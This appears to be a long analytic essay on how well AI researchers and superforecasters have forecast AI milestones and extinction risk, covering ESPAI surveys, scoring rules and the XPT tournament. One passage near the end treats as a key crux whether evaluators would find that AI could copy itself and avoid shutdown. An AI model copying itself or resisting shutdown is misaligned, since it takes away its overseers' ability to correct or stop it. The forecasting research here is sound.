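Fine-tuning a model means training it further to improve its performance. ESPAI requires AI to do this, and to patch the security flaw, from a one-sentence description and "without more input from humans". That condition is hard to check from news reports. Decrypt (October 2026), in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The Associated Press (November 2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising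 the stakes*, described organizations racing to patch flaws that AI had found, which shows AI doing the first half of the security task.

The forecasts for physical work were less accurate. The 2016 respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop employee by 2021, which was too early even if robots have learned to do so since 2023. It is too soon to judge the forecast for truck driving, much of which takes place on freeways. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, but the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide in November 2026, as Fortune reported that month in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

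### Why successes alone give the wrong impression

Scoring only the milestones that AI has already reached makes forecasts look too late. Suppose survey respondents predict that AI will reach two milestones in 2025, and it reaches one in 2020 and the other in 2030. Someone scoring the forecasts in 2026 would count only the first milestone, which came five years early. By 2031 both would count, and the average error would be zero.

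In Alexander's grading, AI had reached 11 of the 32 milestones from the 2016 survey by 2023, on average 2.1 years before the forecast dates. Six other milestones had forecast dates of 2023 or earlier but had not been reached, and some were already three years late. Including these six, with their delays counted up to 2023, cuts the average lead to 0.8 years. The true average must be lower, because those delays were still growing.

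Sorting all 32 milestones by forecast and outcome gives a fuller picture.

| | Reached by 2023 | Not reached by 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for 2023 or earlier | 5 | 6 |
| Forecast for after 2023 | 6 | 15 |

The respondents expected AI to reach 11 of the 32 milestones by 2023, and it reached 11, so they judged the overall pace very well. They were much worse at predicting which ones it would reach. AI had reached only five of the 11 they expected, and picking 11 at random would have got about four right on average.

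One of Alexander's later tables lists two of the 11 successes as unreached: transcribing speech and building a 3D model of a scene from a video. Excluding them leaves nine, which is still close to 11.

The milestones that arrived earlier than forecast mostly involved language and code, while the late ones included three about video games and one about laundry. Improvements in language models brought several milestones at once, so the 32 forecasts are far from independent tests. The same respondents would have looked too optimistic if the survey had included more questions about robots and fewer about text.

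### A test that uses all the probabilities

A milestone that arrives before its year of even odds isn't necessarily a mistake, because respondents gave it some chance of arriving early. A better test adds up the probabilities for every milestone. If Fᵢ(T) is the group's probability that AI will reach milestone i by date T, then

expected number reached = F₁(T) + F₂(T) + … + Fₙ(T)

If three milestones have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the expected number reached is the sum of those probabilities, which is one. This method treats reached and unreached milestones alike, so it avoids the bias from counting only successes.

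Zhang and colleagues used it to score two surveys as of January 1, 2022.

| Survey | Expected | Range consistent with the forecasts | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.92 | 1 to 7 | 2 |
| 2019 | 1.65 | 0 to 4 | 1 |

In both surveys, AI reached fewer milestones than expected, but the totals were well within the range that chance would produce. This is a weak test, since almost any result from one to seven milestones would have fitted the 2016 forecasts. The true range is probably wider because one advance can lead to several milestones.

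The scoring also depends on the grader. Zhang and colleagues count poker and Atari as the two successes from the 2016 survey. They credit Agent57, a DeepMind system, with beating the human benchmark on Atari games in March 2020, but Alexander still listed that milestone as unreached in 2023. Alexander dates writing simple Python code and grouping unfamiliar images to 2021, while Zhang and colleagues count neither as reached by the end of that year. They agree on only one success by then, poker.

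### The 2022 respondents did worse

AI Impacts repeated the 32 questions in the summer of 2022. By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine of the milestones by the following year, all before the dates the respondents gave. This is weak evidence of a severe bias, because the earliest date the respondents gave for any milestone was 2024, so a check in 2023 could find only forecasts that were too slow.

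The evidence against the 2022 respondents' forecasts is stronger. AI reached eight of the nine milestones before even the dates by which respondents gave it a 10% chance of doing so, and it had already reached some of them when the survey took place. Respondents expected AI to play poker at World Series standard by 2027, but Pluribus did so in 2019. They expected AI to write simple Python code by 2025, a milestone Alexander dates to 2021.

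Respondents might have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something AI could already do, and so imagined a harder version of the task. To test this explanation, Alexander looked at five milestones that AI hadn't reached when respondents answered, but did reach with ChatGPT about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected these to take between four and ten years. Alexander also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks respondents expected soonest and the tasks AI managed.

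The most natural explanation is that researchers know their own specialty better than the rest of the field. Someone who works on computer vision may not have followed poker programs. Because ESPAI assigns tasks at random, most answers about any one task come from people who don't work on it. A survey that sent each question to the relevant specialists might be more accurate, though those specialists would also have more reason to believe in their own field's progress.

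### Mathematics in 2026

The largest error so far is in mathematics. Respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gave AI a 50% chance of wiring a new house by 2040, routinely producing publishable theorems by 2045 and solving a long-unsolved mathematical problem by 2050. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before these mathematical achievements.

AI solved several famous problems in 2026. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds (Live Science, September 2026, *Why would you ruin your career?*). In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, found with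 Anthropic's AI model Claude (Understanding AI, November 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). A computer checked every step, and the community that maintains the checking software certified the proof the next day.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

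ESPAI's question describes an AI that is given a list of long-unsolved problems, such as the seven prize problems, and solves one "without more input from humans". The Riemann proof doesn't clearly meet that condition. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026), and such guidance is human input beyond the problem itself.

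Navier–Stokes is a stronger candidate, but people dispute where the method came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents began with an important human idea, even if nobody helped them afterward.

These doubts matter less because the survey counts a task as "feasible" if a leading lab could build a system to do it unaided within a year. A system that outpaces an expert partway through a proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that a lab could. Even if AI couldn't solve such a problem unaided until 2030, the forecast would still have been 20 years too late.

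The milestone on publishable theorems is harder to settle, although respondents expected it five years sooner. It requires AI to work "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems as well as prove them, whereas people had already posed the Riemann and Navier–Stokes problems. A long proof contains many intermediate results that the AI had to think of, and some would probably be publishable alone, but finding steps towards a given theorem is different from choosing which theorems are worth proving.

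The forecasts got the order of the tasks wrong as well as the dates. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it solved a long-unsolved mathematics problem. If AI solved such a problem in 2026, the AI bestseller should have appeared in 2006. Respondents may have ranked the tasks by how hard people find them. But a computer can check a mathematical proof, so an AI system can make many attempts and learn which ones work. Novel-writing and house wiring lack this advantage.

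Respondents put the even-odds date too late and also gave too little probability to an early surprise. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked 20 researchers to name years for the milestone on publishable theorems. The median answer gave a 10% chance by 2029, and the most optimistic respondent gave a 50% chance only by 2027. In 2023 the signs that progress would come sooner were still weak. Grace and colleagues note that in April 2024 a major annual report still placed AI behind people at competition mathematics, three months before DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

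### What revisions can show

We can look at how the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has changed without waiting for HLMI to arrive. The date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That shift is too large to be chance, and it may seem to prove that the previous forecasts were biased toward late dates.

Well-founded forecasts shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. If you expect to give an event a higher probability next year, you already have a reason to give it a higher probability today. In symbols, if pₜ is today's probability and E means the average over everything you might learn by next year, then

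E[pₜ₊₁] = pₜ

A single large revision doesn't break this rule. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and sees a 25% chance of a breakthrough in the coming year. A breakthrough would raise the estimate to 70%, and a year without one would lower it to 30%. The average is 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%, which equals the current forecast. If the breakthrough happens, the estimate rises by 30 percentage points even though the original forecast was sound. ChatGPT and GPT-4, both released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, could have prompted a revision of this kind.

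The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to the date by which HLMI has a 50% chance of having arrived, which can reasonably move later. For example, suppose a forecaster thinks HLMI has the same small chance of arriving every year, and the 50% date is 30 years away. After ten years without HLMI, that date is still 30 years away, so it has moved ten years later. The forecaster has been consistent, because the original forecast included a 21% chance that HLMI would arrive in those ten years.

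Forecasts of HLMI up to 2023 don't show a steady drift toward earlier or later dates. To show a bias, we would need many revisions that mostly went the same way, and ESPAI has published only two for HLMI. The closely related forecast for full automation of labor moved later by 26 years between 2016 and 2022, then earlier by 48 years by 2023. When Zhang and colleagues went back to 49 people from the 2016 survey about three years later, the group's HLMI date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though a change that large could be chance in so small a group.

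Revisions by other groups add less evidence than they seem to. Grace and colleagues cite the forecasting website Metaculus, where the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Many forecasters read the same news, so when they all revise in one direction, they may be reacting to a single surprise.

The 2022 respondents predicted that AI would take years to play poker and write simple Python code, when it could already do both. These errors are better evidence of a bias than the size of the later 13-year revision, because anyone who knew what AI could already do could have predicted that the forecasts would move earlier once respondents caught up. Part of the revision may therefore have been a correction that better-informed respondents would have made in 2022.

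The task forecasts changed little over the same year. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, for an average change of one year. The forecast for publishable theorems hardly moved. If researchers had based their HLMI date on the tasks a machine must master, a 13-year change in that date should have come with larger changes in the forecasts for the hardest tasks. Zhang and colleagues also found no correlation between individuals' forecasts for the milestones and for human-level AI. Researchers seem to answer the HLMI question from a general impression of progress, so accurate milestone forecasts give only limited support to their HLMI date.

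### Older predictions

Predictions of human-level AI have a poor record. Müller and Bostrom cite Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) on how often such predictions have been inaccurate, and add that they tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when people make them. Alexander describes a similar pattern, with a distance of 30 years, as Platt's Law, after Charles Platt. A prediction 30 years ahead is near enough to interest people, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it.

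The ESPAI dates don't follow this pattern. Respondents placed HLMI 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. For the individual tasks, Alexander found that the median date moved three years later between 2016 and 2022, half the six-year shift that would have kept the tasks equally far away.

Respondents to early surveys expected slower progress than individual AI pioneers famously predicted. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. The most common answer was more than 50 years, which proved correct. Michie also asked about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

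### From capabilities to extinction

A good record of forecasting AI capabilities would not show that researchers can estimate the risk of extinction. To forecast when AI will write Python code, a researcher can extend recent progress and learn from earlier mistakes. The risk of extinction also depends on whether advanced AI would have harmful goals, whether people could control it, and how governments and companies would respond. Machine learning research gives researchers less practice with these questions.

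Dozens of capability milestones can reveal a poor forecaster within a few years, but we can't score extinction forecasts in the same way. Humanity's survival would barely distinguish an estimate of 5% from one of 0.1%. The first forecaster gave survival a 95% chance and the second gave it 99.9%, so survival favors the second by a ratio of only 1.05.

The mathematics error doesn't show whether the well-known 5% risk estimate is too low or too high. Faster progress could raise the risk by leaving less time for safety research, but AI that is good at mathematics could also lower it by helping to make other AI systems safer. The respondents didn't treat an earlier date as a reason for more concern, since their mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell between 2022 and 2023.

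The milestone scores are more useful as evidence of how carefully people answer. Respondents who predicted that AI would take years to gain abilities it already had were probably giving quick impressions, and they had even less evidence to use when they estimated the chance of extinction. This is a reason to put a wide range around the 5% estimate, in both directions.

The 2023 survey includes some questions that should eventually provide a better test of researchers' judgment about AI's dangers than their forecasts for poker or laundry. Grace and colleagues asked whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, and 61% of respondents thought this unlikely or very unlikely. They also asked how likely it is that at least some leading systems will have each of 11 traits by 2043. The median answer was below an even chance for only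 one trait, taking actions to gain power.

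## How superforecasters are selected, rewarded and questioned

The milestone forecasts suggest that many AI researchers answer surveys based on quick general impressions. An alternative is to ask superforecasters, who have forecast other events unusually well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%.

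### A record on short-term questions

In 2011, IARPA, a research agency that serves US intelligence, started a forecasting tournament. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had already studied the limits of expert judgment, had a team that recruited thousands of volunteers and asked them for probabilities on matters such as Spanish bond yields and clashes in the South China Sea. At the end of each year, the team compared the forecasts with what had happened and called roughly the most accurate 2% of volunteers superforecasters.

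Any such ranking has to account for question difficulty, because someone who forecasts only easy questions will look highly skilled. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, ranks people by how much more accurate they were than the crowd, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

The superforecasters' record mostly covers events no more than two years ahead. A commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* adds that Tetlock was skeptical about the value of longer-term forecasts.

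Superforecasters do have an advantage within that range. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked 17 superforecasters and 1,284 members of an online survey panel to forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than a month ahead. The superforecasters were clearly more accurate on the main measure, even compared with panel members who could win $100 for accuracy. They also spent a median of 135 minutes on the task, compared with 41 for that group, so effort may explain some of their advantage.

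### How a scoring rule rewards honesty

A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring forecasts under which people expect the best score by stating their real probability. The best-known example is the Brier score. If a forecaster reports a probability r, the score is

(r − x)²

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 10% chance. If the forecaster reports 10%, the expected score is

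0.1 × (0.10 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.10 − 0)² = 0.081 + 0.009 = 0.0900

If the forecaster reports 1% instead, the expected score is

0.1 × (0.01 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.01 − 0)² = 0.09801 + 0.00009 = 0.0981

A forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance of happening would score better by reporting 1% whenever the event doesn't happen, which they expect nine times out of ten. But when the event does happen, the extra penalty for having reported 1% is large enough that reporting 10% scores better on average. For a belief p and a reported probability r, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (r − p)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when r equals p.

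Under the Brier score, the reward for honesty is small when the probabilities are small. If an organizer pays $1,000 minus $1,000 times the score, someone who thinks the probability is 10% but reports 1% loses $8.10 on average, while someone who thinks it is 3% but reports 0.38% loses 69 cents. The score therefore gives people little reason to work out which of the two XPT medians is closer to the truth, even if the organizer could pay them.

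The organizer can't pay forecasters for accuracy on extinction by 2100. If humanity died out, nobody would be left to pay or collect, so forecasters could be paid only if it survived. The score would then always be r², the square of the forecast probability, and a forecaster who wanted the money would do best to answer 0%, whatever they believed. The date is also too distant. At 5% interest, $1,000 due in 2100 was worth about $22 in 2022, and most of the participants will be dead by 2100.

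Forecasters also can't learn from their mistakes until the outcomes are known. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) lists slow feedback on accuracy as one reason ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

The institute's substitute is reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. The organizer divides skilled forecasters into separate groups and pays each person according to how close they come to the other group's median. The organizer can therefore score answers to a question about 2100 as soon as everyone has responded.

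The method depends on what forecasters expect of one another. Karger and colleagues imagine three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all win without doing any work by answering zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always researches carefully, and expect careful research to lead everyone to the same number, their best strategy is to do the research too.

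In the same 2021 study, Karger and colleagues tested whether the method produces accurate forecasts. They randomly assigned the panel members to three groups. The first group could win money for a good Brier score, and the second for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The third entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

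This is good evidence that the reward makes people try harder. It is much weaker evidence about forecasts of extinction, because the test used questions on which careful people can look up the same recent data and reach similar answers. Careful people already disagree about AI risk and know that they do.

That disagreement is where the method can reward conformity. In a simplified version of the study's model, people care about two things, the truth (with weight a) and the prize for matching others (with weight b). If T is someone's honest estimate and O is what they expect others to say, their best report is

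r = (aT + bO) / (a + b)

If forecasters expect others to reach the same estimate, O equals T and they report T. But if they believe the risk is 10%, expect others to say 1%, and care three times as much about the prize as about the truth, they should report (10% + 3 × 1%) / 4, or 3.25%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another. This reply holds only if a strong record on short-term questions makes forecasters trust one another's views about 2100.

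For each date after 2030, XPT asked participants for their own forecast and, separately, for a prediction of what the experts and the superforecasters would say, according to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. This reduced the pressure to conform, because someone could answer 10% and still earn a good score by predicting that others would say 1%. But the score then depended only on the prediction about other people, which left little direct reward for getting one's own forecast right.

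### How the tournament ran

The institute looked for experts at universities, AI laboratories and organizations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. One call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked applicants initial questions about their views on existential risk. Hundreds of people applied. Two analysts judged their expertise from their publications and work history, and a third resolved disagreements.

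The institute chose 80 experts, of whom 32 specialized in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons, nine in climate, and 15 in long-run risks to humanity generally. With 89 superforecasters, that made 169 participants.

From June to October 2022 they worked through four stages:

1. Each person forecast alone.
2. Participants discussed the questions in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters.
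3. Experts and superforecasters worked together in mixed teams and tried to persuade one another.
4. Each team read another team's arguments before its members gave their final forecasts.

The institute offered prizes for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy. But one participant recalled, in a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, often waiting more than a week for feedback, and knowing teammates only as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". By the end, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts had dropped out. The published medians cover 88 of the 89 superforecasters, so they must include answers from some of those who left.

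### The estimates and how little they moved

XPT counted any fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. The groups gave these median probabilities that AI would cause it by 2100:

| Group | Median |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% |
| AI experts | 3% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% |

The AI experts' estimate of 3% is closer to ESPAI's median of 5% than to the superforecasters' estimate, even though ESPAI's question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction within 100 years.

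The expert medians come from small groups of 29 AI experts and 15 general existential risk experts. A 95% confidence interval for the median of 15 answers runs from the fourth lowest to the fourth highest answer, which can be a wide range.

The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from any cause was 1%, and the experts' median for their own fields was 6%. A commenter on the announcement calculated that the upper end of the 95% interval was about twice the lower end for superforecasters and about three times the lower end for experts. Intervals that narrow around 1% and 6% would barely touch, if at all, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the groups.

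These intervals describe how far the median might have moved if the institute had recruited other people of the same kind. They don't show how unsure each person was or how much people within a group disagreed. In the tournament's published data, the highest superforecaster estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they have little risk of being embarrassed, as with a forecast for 2100. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The explanation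 is plausible, but it applies equally to superforecasters who were sure that little would happen.

The people who best predicted others' answers also gave lower risks. Hadshar compares the top fifth of each group with the whole group:

| Group | Everyone's median | Median of the top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

If skill at predicting people carries over to predicting AI, this is a reason to prefer the lower estimates. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people, and superforecasters beat experts only at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known for years. A simpler explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. More than half of the participants were superforecasters, with low estimates, so someone with a low estimate could score well just by assuming that everyone agreed with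 them.

When Hadshar and the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Explanations for the gap

Recruitment may help explain the difference between the experts and the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. About 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent over 200 hours working on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Worried people are more likely to choose that work, so this kind of recruitment should raise the expert median.

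Ties to effective altruism can't fully explain the AI figures, because ESPAI drew its respondents from publication lists with no particular connection to the movement, and their medians were also far above the superforecasters'. A direct test would compare the XPT experts who had attended an effective altruism meetup with those who hadn't.

Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for nuclear war, which suggests that the cause of the gap isn't specific to AI. Experts on nuclear weapons gave a 0.55% chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. For AI the ratio was about eight. Participants who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others. This fits a general difference in outlook, or a tendency for people to specialize in dangers they already consider large.

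Superforecasters' use of base rates could produce such a difference. Forecasters commonly start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in the past. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander observed that the two groups gave similar answers where there was clear past data, as on global warming, and differed on events without precedent. Human extinction has never happened, so a forecaster who starts from human history will begin near zero, while one who starts from what happened to other species when humans arrived will begin much higher. A forecaster's track record on elections and oil prices doesn't show which comparison is right for AI.

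Differences in knowledge of AI are harder to judge. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met in the tournament. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, but he saw only a small fraction of the participants. He also found that many superforecasters dismissed recent progress as hype, and that the tournament's 59 questions left too little time to discuss why.

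If doubts about AI progress caused the gap, it should shrink when everyone assumes rapid progress. The institute tested this in a follow-up survey that asked participants to suppose AGI would exist by 2070. The figures below come from those who responded.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |

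The assumption reduced the ratio, but most of the gap remained. The groups seem to disagree more about what AGI would do than about whether it will arrive. The comparison is rough because the second question did not require AI to be the cause.

Superforecasters and AI experts answered in the same format, so format can't easily explain the gap between them. It could matter if experts were more sensitive to it, since college graduates gave much lower answers in the "1 in X" format. However, both groups were willing to give very small percentages. For extinction from AI by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001% and the AI experts' was 0.02%.

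Forecasts also depend on which skilled forecasters are asked. Metaculus, which has a good forecasting record, gave a 1.9% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, five times the XPT superforecasters' figure and not far below the AI experts'. Alexander suggests that Metaculus may attract people who already worry about existential risk. If so, selection affects groups of good forecasters as well as surveys of researchers.

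### An attempt to find the source of the disagreement

Some readers of the XPT results thought the two sides had not talked enough. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people, one subject and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this project as an adversarial collaboration, because opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed.

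The study recruited 11 skeptics of AI risk (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 experts who were concerned about it. The concerned experts had been recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other people in effective altruism. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote to one another and held video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

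| Median chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned experts | 25% | 20% |

"Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The five-point fall among the concerned participants was partly due to outside events. Three of the six who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

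The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how much experts and superforecasters disagree in general. The lack of movement is more informative, because each side could summarize the other's arguments well, which makes misunderstanding an unlikely cause. This is evidence against the idea that superforecasters would agree with the experts if they understood the case for concern, though some doubt remains because the concerned side put in fewer hours.

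The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. For example, a skeptic might put the risk at 1% and the chance of some warning sign at 20%. Seeing the sign would raise the skeptic's risk estimate to 3.37%, and its absence would lower the estimate to 0.41%. At least half of the people in each group had a crux that was roughly this informative or more so.

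One of the best cruxes was whether an organization such as METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Skeptics said they would worry more if this happened, and the concerned said they would worry less if it didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average. Most of the disagreement was about things nobody expects to observe by 2030.

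The sides were closer on the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics saw a 30% chance and the concerned a 40% chance of a very bad outcome, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery caused by AI. But they disagreed about timing. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the skeptics. Because of this, their risk estimates differ much more when a question covers only the years to 2100.

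Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to differences in worldview. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. Participants also said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. This may be sensible, since respected colleagues may have noticed something new, but it means the judgments of the 11 people on each side were not independent.

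### What a tournament fixes and what it adds

Careless answers are less of a problem in a tournament than in an open survey. ESPAI respondents typically took about 15 minutes, while XPT participants had months to look things up, write down their reasons and hear objections, so the XPT answers are less likely to be first impressions.

Selection was also much stronger in the XPT. Experts had to want to spend months arguing with strangers about human extinction, and half of those who started dropped out. One commenter on the tournament's results suggested that this favors experts who are open to unusual ideas, and who may therefore find arguments about extinction more convincing. Superforecasters already forecast as a hobby, so joining was a less unusual choice for them. The commenter proposed giving participants personality tests and recruiting a third group, made up of academics who work on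 unrelated subjects.

Picking people by their forecasting record can also bias the selection toward those who give low estimates of rare events. Suppose a tournament has 20 questions about unrelated disasters, each with a true chance of 2%. There is a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that none of them happens. If none does, someone who answers 0% every time beats someone who correctly answers 2%. Adding many other questions dilutes this effect, but the results still can't show whether the winners can tell a 0.4% risk from a 3% one. Later scores haven't settled the matter either. Experts and superforecasters performed about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

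Combining the two methods would show how much of the gap comes from selection. AI Impacts could pick 200 ESPAI respondents at random and pay them enough that nearly all would agree to spend 30 hours on the extinction question, with the same materials and discussions as a group of superforecasters. If their median fell from 5% toward 0.4%, the original answers were probably hasty. If it stayed near 5%, neither haste nor the recruitment of worried experts would explain the difference well.

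## Experts and superforecasters compared on accuracy

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions that experts and superforecasters answered in the XPT in 2022. The 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. The two groups' accuracy can be compared on these questions, whereas their forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades.

### Overall accuracy

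Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The accuracy of the best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and chance could easily produce a gap that small.

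Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Some of this advantage may come from effort, since tournament participants had months to work on their answers.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The questions therefore mostly rewarded people for expecting little to happen, which makes them a poor test of who can foresee a sudden change.

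### Results on AI alone

AI changed suddenly, and both experts and superforecasters underestimated the change. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the results AI achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the best high school students.

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
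|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

One forecaster quoted in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* notes that the best score on the MATH benchmark rose from 7% in 2021 to 90% in 2024.

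Experts gave each of these outcomes at least twice the probability that superforecasters did. The ratios in the last column show how strongly each outcome favors the experts' forecasts. If the four outcomes were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. But they are far from independent, because better language models raised all the scores at once. If the four outcomes count as a single result, the evidence favors the experts by a factor of only two to four. The institute also chose these results because they were surprising, from a larger set of XPT questions about AI progress.

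Experts' better AI forecasts may partly reflect a general tendency to expect a lot from the technology they study. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but they were more accurate only in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

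### Near-term accuracy and extinction estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' near-term accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero. These results therefore give no reason to trust the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction risk over the AI experts' 3%. By contrast, the earlier finding was that participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower risk estimates. Skill at predicting colleagues' answers does not seem to be a good stand-in for skill at forecasting events.

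A weak relationship could still exist, because a score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill. Noise shrinks a correlation according to the formula

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences in skill. If that share is 30%, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as 0.14. Even with all 169 participants, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, so the study could easily have missed it.

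More XPT questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### How the groups have revised their views

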